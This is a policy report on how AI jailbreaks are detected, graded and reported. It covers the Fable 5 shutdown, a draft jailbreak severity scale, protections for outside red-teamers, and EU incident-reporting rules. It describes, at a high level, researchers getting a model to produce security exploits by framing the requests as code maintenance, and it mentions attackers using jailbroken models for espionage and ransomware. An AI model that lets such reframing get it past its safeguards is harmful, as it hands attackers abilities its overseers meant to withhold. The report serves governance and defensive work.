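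Some business customers require providers to keep none of their data. Classifiers can still block these customers' requests as they arrive, but the provider can't review them later or connect requests made on different days. An attacker who splits a task into harmless-looking pieces benefits most from this gap. For vetted users, Anthropic is introducing automated monitoring of data that stays with the customer, which could close part of the gap. A provider could also store a count of each account's flags without the text, but an investigator would then have little to examine.

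### Whether providers must tell the police

Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires a provider to report detected misuse to the police. Both require reports of serious incidents, but these go to regulators. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store material for their users, to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled. For most jailbreaks, then, the provider decides whether to call the police.

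A case in Canada shows how difficult it can be to decide whether to tell the police. The user breached OpenAI's usage policy without, as far as is known, using a jailbreak, but the detection process was the same. OpenAI wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that its automated system had detected a ChatGPT account, people had reviewed it, and the company had banned it in June 2025. OpenAI didn't tell the police because the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two at home and six at a secondary school. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, DW reported.

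The ban also failed, because the attacker opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the police published the attacker's name, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. The company promised to get better at recognising banned users who return, and changed its criteria so that a similar case would now lead to a referral.

In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law specialist at the University of Calgary, considers a reporting law possible but calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable". The base-rate calculation supports her. Geist (2026) adds a privacy objection. When Canada's government considered compulsory monitoring and rapid police reports for online platforms in 2021, critics warned that companies would report too much and that surveillance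 of lawful speech would grow. That concern is stronger for private chatbot conversations, since people tell chatbots things they would never post.

The Canadian government has since proposed a more modest rule. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission to enforce it, as Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) explains. Companies would have to report their criteria and procedures for notifying the police about dangerous users, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). The same article describes it as uncertain whether OpenAI had a duty to notify the police under existing law. A disclosure rule like this lets each company set its own threshold for notification but requires it to tell officials what that threshold is. That seems a sensible first step, because nobody yet has good figures on how many innocent people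 each threshold would expose.

### Reports from outside researchers

A provider's monitoring misses any jailbreak that no classifier flags and no reviewer reads, but outside researchers can find and report some of these. After Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model for the company to review and grade.

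Researchers take a risk when they do this work, because from the provider's side a careful test looks like an attack. The provider might close their accounts or threaten to sue. Measure 3.5 therefore forbids signatories to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The protection has five conditions. The evaluators must:

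1. not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the signatory has expressly allowed it;
2. not intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and if they do come across such data, collect only what is necessary, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as the law permits;
3. not intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security;
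4. not use their findings to threaten the signatory, its users or others, although disclosure under a policy and timetable agreed beforehand doesn't count as a threat;
5. follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The ban on threats addresses a real problem. One criminal in Anthropic's 2026 threat report claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies while also breaking into and extorting them. The condition on public safety is harder to apply. A tester has to obtain dangerous text to prove that a jailbreak for biological weapons works, and the Code doesn't specify how much is acceptable.

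Under the Code, a disclosure procedure also can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after the signatory learns of the findings. The signatory may take longer only if this is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase systemic risk. This exception could cover many of the most important findings, since publishing a working universal jailbreak before the provider has fixed it would often increase the risk. The Code names nobody to settle disputes about the exception, so in practice the signatory decides first. Even so, the limit would be hard to reconcile with the open-ended non-disclosure agreements that Gleave describes.

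Measure 3.5 gives evaluators legal protection and free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its chains of thought where these exist, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory can withhold this access if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one the signatory has already assessed. Signatories may not train their models on evaluators' inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. This restriction stops a provider from training a model to refuse the exact attacks in a test and then presenting the better score as greater robustness. It also means that a provider may need the evaluator's consent before training on a reported jailbreak to fix it.

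### Researchers whom no provider selected

The Code's ban on retaliation appears to protect only the evaluators whom a signatory has chosen, so it would not cover a student who finds a jailbreak by chance or an academic whose application failed. Signatories must publish their selection criteria, but they decide how many evaluators are adequate and whom to accept.

Independent researchers depend mostly on the provider's own terms for protection. A bounty programme may promise not to sue or ban participants who stay within its rules, but the provider writes those rules, and a programme for cyber jailbreaks need not protect someone who tests for biological ones. Anonymous reporting channels, one of the Code's examples, would reduce the risk of retaliation, but a researcher who stays anonymous can't easily publish the work or collect a reward. EU whistleblower law protects people who learn of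 a breach through their work, such as a provider's employees and contractors, so it leaves out most independent researchers.

Unless the provider has promised not to take action, a researcher who breaks the terms of service can lose the account and may face a civil claim. Criminal liability depends on national computer-crime law, which legislators mostly wrote with break-ins in mind, and it isn't obvious that jailbreaking a chatbot through a valid account counts as one. A researcher who is unsure of the law may tell nobody about a jailbreak, and the provider then learns of it only when its own monitoring catches somebody using it.

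## The Fable 5 suspension and the grading of jailbreak severity

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. Within days, the US government had barred foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic had shut it down worldwide. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed scale for grading jailbreak severity. Anthropic published a draft scale in July.

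### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable 5 to do security work that it normally refused, by presenting the work as ordinary code maintenance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the finding reached the government. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies called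 officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

On Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at Anthropic told Axios. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

In the letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required a licence "until further notice" before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a specific company that it needs an export licence. The law firm says that applying such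 controls to AI models and to access to them is unprecedented.

US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, it disabled both models for everyone.

The legal basis was doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially ones people use only through a programming interface. It could also conflict with free-speech rulings that protect published computer code. A congressional letter of 18 June, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), described the order as a significant new use of export-control powers that raised questions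 for the whole US industry.

### What each side said about the order

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, claimed on social media that weekend that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Other officials called the controls a last resort after hours of discussion. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

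In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and it objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of such a finding. It also argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so under a law with a fair and transparent process.

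The two accounts agree that officials wanted the model fixed or withdrawn and that Anthropic thought the jailbreak too minor to justify that. They conflict on how much warning and explanation the company received.

The fullest official explanation came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions in Congress. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carries out such evaluations. The State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order, because an is-informed letter doesn't require their review.

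The government has not said publicly what that evaluation found. It is also unclear whether officials had asked Amazon to test the model, and what the other companies told them. According to Nolan, the news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access with it.

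Other grievances may have contributed. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting by *The Washington Post* that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given more organisations access to its Mythos models, and officials suspected that one organisation with access, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. If the jailbreak was only the last of several complaints, other providers can learn little from the episode about how serious a jailbreak must be before the US government acts.

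### Did the jailbreak help attackers?

A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so a request for repairs can also reveal where a program is vulnerable. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She argues in *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) that defenders need this kind of help with repairs and that it should not count as a bypass. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, on the grounds that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in much the same way.

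Anthropic tested this claim and found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because getting help with simple flaws doesn't show whether the same technique would also have gotten Fable 5 to help with difficult ones. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, and one told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same threat, because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On that view, any way around the safeguards of such a powerful model is worrying, even if the first results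 it produces are harmless.

Anthropic somewhat understated the finding by describing it as routine defensive work. Defenders do write exploits to test repairs, but the model had produced one despite classifiers meant to block them.

Settling the disagreement would have required testing Amazon's technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither side has published such a test.

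### The new classifier and the end of the controls

Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the technology would reach people it was not meant for, and had found the safeguards appropriate. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

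Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies only to this technique, so it doesn't measure Fable 5's general resistance to jailbreaks.

Moussouris's prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem looks wrong, at least for the technique as Amazon reported it. She was partly right that trying would only make the model worse for defenders, since the new classifier interrupted more harmless programming work.

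CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the shutdown. Both can be true, because a system can resist serious attacks very well and still let a borderline request through. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that its testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 within their budget in July, which offers some independent support for the updated safeguards.

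Neither side has said publicly whether the classifier, the tests or Anthropic's promises persuaded the government to lift the controls.

### What Anthropic promised, and whether it is binding

Anthropic published a list of commitments to the US government on the day the controls ended. Some of them continue work it was already doing.

- **Early access.** When a model substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, government testers will get the model and its safeguards before the general release, with Anthropic's staff to help them.
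- **Notification.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the appropriate officials, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response. It will also send them its threat reports before publication.
- **Research.** The company will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint work on AI security.
- **Common standards.** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

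Anthropic is also creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day. The team will read what researchers send in rather than monitor what users do. Such a team would probably have made little difference in June, when Anthropic already had Amazon's report and disagreed with officials about the report's importance. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

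Lutnick gave a shorter list of what Anthropic had agreed to do, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*: look for security risks on its own initiative and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and contribute to standards for later models. The list does not include early access, so Anthropic may have offered that on its own rather than as a condition of the deal.

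The published commitments apply only to Anthropic, and no statute requires them. They contain no fixed deadlines, and Anthropic decides what makes a jailbreak "significant" and which officials are "appropriate". Unless Anthropic and the US government have signed an unpublished agreement, the commitments would be hard to enforce in court. They also concern only the US government, so they don't entitle the EU's AI Office to be told about a jailbreak.

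Anthropic still has a strong reason to keep its word. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change". Kessler, speaking to Congress about developers that don't follow the voluntary route in a June 2026 executive order, said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The threat therefore extends to companies that have made no promises, and one person described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

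This kind of pressure could discourage companies from reporting jailbreaks. A provider that tells officials about a minor jailbreak might have its product suspended for weeks, which it might have avoided by keeping quiet. An agreed measure of severity would reduce that risk if officials accepted it.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes.

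| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The model works at an expert's level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability only | Many different offensive tasks |
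| Ease of weaponization | How little skill and effort an attacker who knows the technique needs | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it confidential | Already public |

Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about expertise in handling AI models. A jailbreak that takes a week of careful prompting but lets the model find flaws no human expert could find would score high for gain and low for ease. Unreliable output lowers the gain, because an attacker who has to sort real flaws from false ones still supplies much of the expertise.

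The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Adding makes sense if each point multiplies the danger by roughly the same factor. If that factor were 2, a jailbreak with three more points than another would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as dangerous, whichever axes the points came from. Anthropic describes the scale only as "logarithmic in spirit", so it doesn't commit to a particular factor.

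Simply adding the scores would give a well-known, easy trick points for ease and discoverability even if it unlocked nothing useful and posed no danger. The draft therefore has a separate rule that a capability gain of zero ends the scoring and makes the finding CJS-0.

Adding the scores also means that a jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 gets the same total as one with a gain of 4 if it scores one point higher on each of the other axes. This is harder to defend, because it could put a widely shared trick that slightly helps beginners on the same level as a technique that gives experts a dangerous new ability.

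The draft partly addresses this by treating the calculated level as a minimum that graders can raise but never lower. Reasons for raising it include a single very severe output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with others. The rule prevents a company from lowering an embarrassing result after calculating it, but the company can still give low scores on the axes in the first place.

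*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the examples at the two ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a harmless database attack of the sort found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free program that a vast number of other programs use to record their activity. It let attackers run their own code on other people's computers and became public in December 2021.

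Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the Log4Shell flaw at different times. Two versions are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw. The jailbreak therefore gives attackers something extremely valuable and gets a high score for capability gain. In a third version, a present-day model does the same thing, but every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

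The same rule applies to the bookshop's chatbot. Tricking it into naming the murderer in a novel that comes out next month would be a serious leak, but the same trick gives a reader nothing new once newspapers have printed the ending.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0, since weaker models could produce the same results. An official who believed the technique could unlock more of the model's abilities would have scored it much higher. The scale couldn't have settled that disagreement in June, but it would have made clear that both sides needed evidence about capability gain.

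### When competitors' models improve

Because the scale measures a jailbreak against existing tools, the baseline rises whenever another company releases a better model. A jailbreak rated critical in January could be rated informational by June, even though the provider has fixed nothing and criminals can do as much damage with it as before.

The rule also treats companies unequally. The first developer whose model gains a dangerous new ability gets high severity scores for its jailbreaks, while later developers can point out that the first one's model already offers the same help. Once several models offer it, each company can argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing. That may be true of each company separately, but attackers would have fewer options if all of them fixed their models.

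An experiment by Riegler and colleagues shows that the comparison is easy to get wrong. They hid nine weaknesses in a program and built software around a very small AI model to help it search. The full system found all nine. Without the parts the researchers had built by hand, the model found none that passed a crash test, and it cited the correct line of code for only two. A grader who wanted a low score for capability gain could therefore build elaborate software around a weak model and report that "existing tools" can do the job.

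The draft partly accounts for this problem. As Riegler and colleagues summarise the rule, the gain is zero only if a publicly available tool gets an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with equivalent supporting software and no extra expert input. Applying the rule fairly still requires a careful experiment, and someone has to decide what counts as equivalent.

### Who does the grading

The grader will often be the company whose safeguards failed. It has the best access to the model and the logs, but a high score could bring it bad publicity, an expensive repair or another government order. According to Gleave, developers dispute the severity of outside testers' findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act at all. The CJS scale would give developers and testers common terms for arguing about severity, but the draft provides no independent party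 to settle their disputes.

If a trusted researcher reports a technique to the provider and otherwise keeps it secret, it scores zero for discoverability, so the provider may treat the report as less urgent. Publishing the technique would raise the score. The score reflects the immediate danger accurately, but it could also reward researchers for going public when a company responds slowly.

Outsiders could correct some of this by repeating the grading. They would need the original technique, access to the same version of the safeguards, and comparable tests of other models. CAISI could do this for a provider that cooperates. Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with government testers, but it has not promised to accept their scores.

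### The scale does not cover biology

Fable 5 has separate classifiers for biology, with their own safety margin, but the CJS scale applies only to cyberattacks. Extending the scale to biology would require changing the grading method as well as the examples. To grade a cyber jailbreak, testers can give the same code to other models and see whether those models find the same flaw. No one can safely run a similar test on instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, so graders would depend much more on expert opinion.

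Breadth would also need a different meaning. Under the CJS scale, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. But a technique that works for only one pathogen could still lead to a catastrophe, because people can't be protected within a few days the way software can be patched. A biology scale would probably have to give much more weight to whether the instructions are complete and correct.

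### Comparison with other scoring systems

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Both combine several judgements into one score and assign it a level from low to critical.

The CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, including how an attacker can reach it and how much damage it can do. It doesn't fall when attackers find other ways in. Log4Shell still has its maximum base score of 10 from 2021, although a jailbreak that gets a model to find it today would be rated CJS-0. A CVSS score is also easier to check, since outsiders can usually obtain the affected version of a program and test it. With a hosted model, the provider can change the classifiers overnight, and then nobody outside the company can reproduce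 the original result.

The AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN has a different formula for jailbreaks, which 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × danger of the output)

0DIN gives a technique that works on every model tested 4 points out of 10, regardless of what it lets users do. Its score rises when a jailbreak affects many companies, whereas Anthropic's CJS score can fall when other companies' models provide the same help. 0DIN's approach is better for finding industry-wide weaknesses, and Anthropic's is better for judging what an attacker gains from one model.

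### Status in late 2026

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have been working on the framework with Anthropic, but this doesn't commit them to grading their own models with it. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Those criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The idea therefore has wider industry backing, but it remains a proposal, and no government is known to have adopted either system as a test for when to restrict a model.

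Anthropic already uses severity terms in its own documents, and reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. If "critical" means the same as in the July draft, that statement covers only CJS-4, and the model could still have jailbreaks that Anthropic would rate as high.

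## When a jailbreak must be reported under EU law

The EU's reporting duty depends on the harm a jailbreak has caused, so providers may never have to report a technique with the highest grade on Anthropic's severity scale. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty applies whether or not a provider has signed the Code of Practice, but only the Code sets deadlines in days.

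### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an AI system's incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

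The list is closed, so a jailbreak that only breaks the provider's usage policy or embarrasses the company doesn't count. But the harm doesn't have to be systemic. One death is enough, because Article 55(1)(c) doesn't mention systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the most detailed reading of the definition of a serious incident. Article 73 is a separate duty, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The guidance expressly excludes reports about general-purpose models, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft in August 2026. But Articles 55 and 73 use the same definition, so the Commission would need a reason to read it differently under Article 55.

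The definition of a serious incident refers to an AI system, while Article 55 covers models. This makes little practical difference, because people use models through chatbots and other products. Recital 115 also connects the two by describing a duty to report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident".

The Act doesn't define "incident", but the draft guidance describes one as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. Under the guidance, malfunctions include a system's failure, under reasonably foreseeable misuse, to perform as its provider intended or as its technical documentation describes. A chatbot that answers a question its developer trained it to refuse fits both descriptions. A provider would therefore struggle to argue that a jailbroken chatbot worked properly because it gave the user the answer they wanted.

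The words "directly or indirectly leads to" require a causal link. Under the draft guidance, an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. For example, an AI system misreads a medical scan, and a doctor relies on the result and gives the wrong treatment. In a jailbreak, the person between the model and the harm acts deliberately. The guidance accepts causation through reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes harm that comes from users' wrong and unexpected use. A provider could argue that jailbreaks are excluded, but the argument would be weak if the provider had tested its model against the same kind of attack.

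A provider might also argue that the attacker could have gotten the same help elsewhere. The phrase "in its concrete form" makes that argument harder to sustain, because an attack with another tool would probably have happened at a different time or in a different way. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain on Anthropic's scale could therefore still lead to a reportable incident.

### Dangerous jailbreaks that have harmed nobody

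A trivial jailbreak that contributes to one death is a serious incident, but the discovery of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons is not if nobody uses it to cause harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls an event that could cause harm but has not done so an "AI hazard". Article 55(1)(c) does not require providers to report hazards.

The Code partly fills this gap with the term "near miss", which the Act doesn't use. Samwald and colleagues define it as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but ultimately did not. Near misses affect a signatory's other work in several ways:

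- The signatory must take information about them into account when it identifies the systemic risks of a model.
- It must reassess its Safety and Security Framework if they are likely to indicate that a model's systemic risks are unacceptable.
- They can be grounds for updating the Model Report.
- If a serious incident does occur, the signatory must report any connected patterns, which can include data on near misses.

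The rules on the Framework and the Model Report also cover near misses involving similar models. A signatory may therefore have to act on a jailbreak of a competitor's model before anyone has tried it on the signatory's model.

None of these rules requires an incident report for a near miss. The AI Office may still learn of one from an updated Model Report, but this can take much longer. The signatory should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and then has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. The good-faith extension of up to 15 business days for a first report also applies to updates.

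A jailbreak still circulating on a forum doesn't quite fit the definition of a near miss, whose words "ultimately did not" suggest that the danger has passed. That shouldn't excuse a provider from updating its Model Report, because near misses are only one example of grounds for an update. Another is a development suggesting that the existing risk assessment is materially inaccurate, and a working universal jailbreak could easily qualify.

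### Finding and reporting incidents under Commitment 9

Commitment 9 of the Code explains how signatories should fulfil the duty in Article 55(1)(c). Providers often can't see harm in their own logs, because it happens after the user has closed the chatbot. Measure 9.1 therefore requires signatories to check outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to consider the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5.

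Signatories must also make it easier for users, companies that build on their models and other third parties to report incidents, by telling them about any direct reporting channels. This is particularly important when a jailbreak affects another company's product, because that company may hear from the victim months before the model's provider learns of the incident.

Under Measure 9.2, a report must eventually contain at least the following information, to the best of the signatory's knowledge:

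1. when the incident began and ended;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material showing how the model was involved;
6. what the signatory has done or intends to do;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, which describes the model's harmful outputs and what contributed to them, including "the inputs used and any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations";
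9. any patterns from monitoring that appear to be connected to the incident.

The eighth item covers jailbreaks and requires the signatory to report the attacker's prompts and how they got past the safeguards. The initial report needs only the first seven items, so it might mention a jailbreak only as part of the chain of events.

The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm. The Code's deadlines largely match those for high-risk systems in *Article 73*.

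| Type of harm | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Code) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 days for an infringement that is widespread across EU countries |

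Under the Code, the reporting deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, not from the jailbreak or the harm. The signatory need only suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm. The deadlines allow for exceptional circumstances, which the Code doesn't define.

The signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. An incident is resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so a slow resolution also delays the final report.

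Signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. This rule doesn't require them to keep all user conversations that long. If a provider deletes its logs after 30 days and the police contact it on day 45, the prompts may be gone. The provider would have to say so in its report, since the Code requires signatories to record what information they lack.

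The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, but Article 3(49) of the Act does not list such a breach among its harms, and the Act's definitions prevail where the two differ. It is unclear whether providers must report a serious breach only when it leads to a listed harm, or whether the Code requires more reports than the Act does.

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, attackers jailbroke Claude and stole data. Copying data doesn't cause deaths or stop the owner from using the original, so the best argument for treating such a theft as a serious incident under the Act is probably that it infringed data-protection obligations. A signatory to the Code would find it hard to deny that the theft was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code.

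### The Commission's template

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents that involve general-purpose models with systemic risk. The form follows Commitment 9, and providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, the form has no field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final, although the Code requires all three for a long incident.

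The template organises the information but doesn't establish when a provider must file it. The Commission appears to have published no guidance on this for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study dated 28 October, interprets Commitment 8, on who within a company manages systemic risk. It can help a provider decide who should lead the response to a serious incident, but not whether a particular jailbreak has caused one.

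The Article 73 guidance may also become relevant later than planned. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the rules on high-risk systems (Mayer Brown, 2026).

### Four invented cases

In these cases, the provider has signed the Code and its model is in the systemic-risk class.

Suppose a student publishes a universal jailbreak that makes a leading chatbot give detailed help with cyberattacks. Thousands of people read the post, but no attack using the jailbreak is known. The provider does not have to file an incident report, because none of the listed harms has occurred. It still has to check outside sources for signs of harm, decide whether the model's risks remain acceptable, and update its Model Report if the jailbreak has materially undermined its case for keeping the model on the market. If an attack comes to light later, the reporting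 deadline runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved, regardless of when the student published the post.

In another case, a user jailbreaks the chatbot into explaining how to make a toxin, reads the answer and does nothing with it. A reviewer finds the exchange in the logs a week later. This isn't reportable either, because nobody has suffered harm, but it may be a near miss if the instructions were accurate enough to use. A jailbreak that only got the chatbot to name the murderer in a detective novel would not be a near miss, because it could not have led to any of the listed harms. If the provider later learns that the user did poison someone, it must report the incident within 10 days if the victim died, or 15 if the victim survived with serious injuries.

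The hospital case is the most urgent. On 1 March, criminals use a jailbroken model to write software that locks a hospital's computers, and the hospital has to stop admitting patients. On 20 March, the police tell the provider that its model wrote part of the software. The provider almost certainly has to report the attack, but the deadline depends on the damage.

The two-day deadline applies if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure and the disruption is both serious and irreversible. Under the draft guidance, a disruption is serious if, for example, it might create an imminent threat to life. Permanent loss of patient records would point to an irreversible disruption, but the disruption would be reversible if the hospital restored everything from backups. If this is still unclear after two days, providers of high-risk systems should send an initial report anyway, according to the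 guidance. The Code has no such instruction, but a signatory would be wise to do the same and report by 22 March.

Even if the disruption was clearly reversible, the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach, so the initial report would be due by 25 March. Harm to patients would be a separate reason to report, since under the draft guidance a longer hospital stay can count as serious harm to health.

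If the provider files its initial report on 22 March, it must file updates by 19 April and 17 May. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July, five months after the attack. Each update must include what the provider has learned about the jailbreak so far, but the root cause analysis doesn't have to be complete until the final report.

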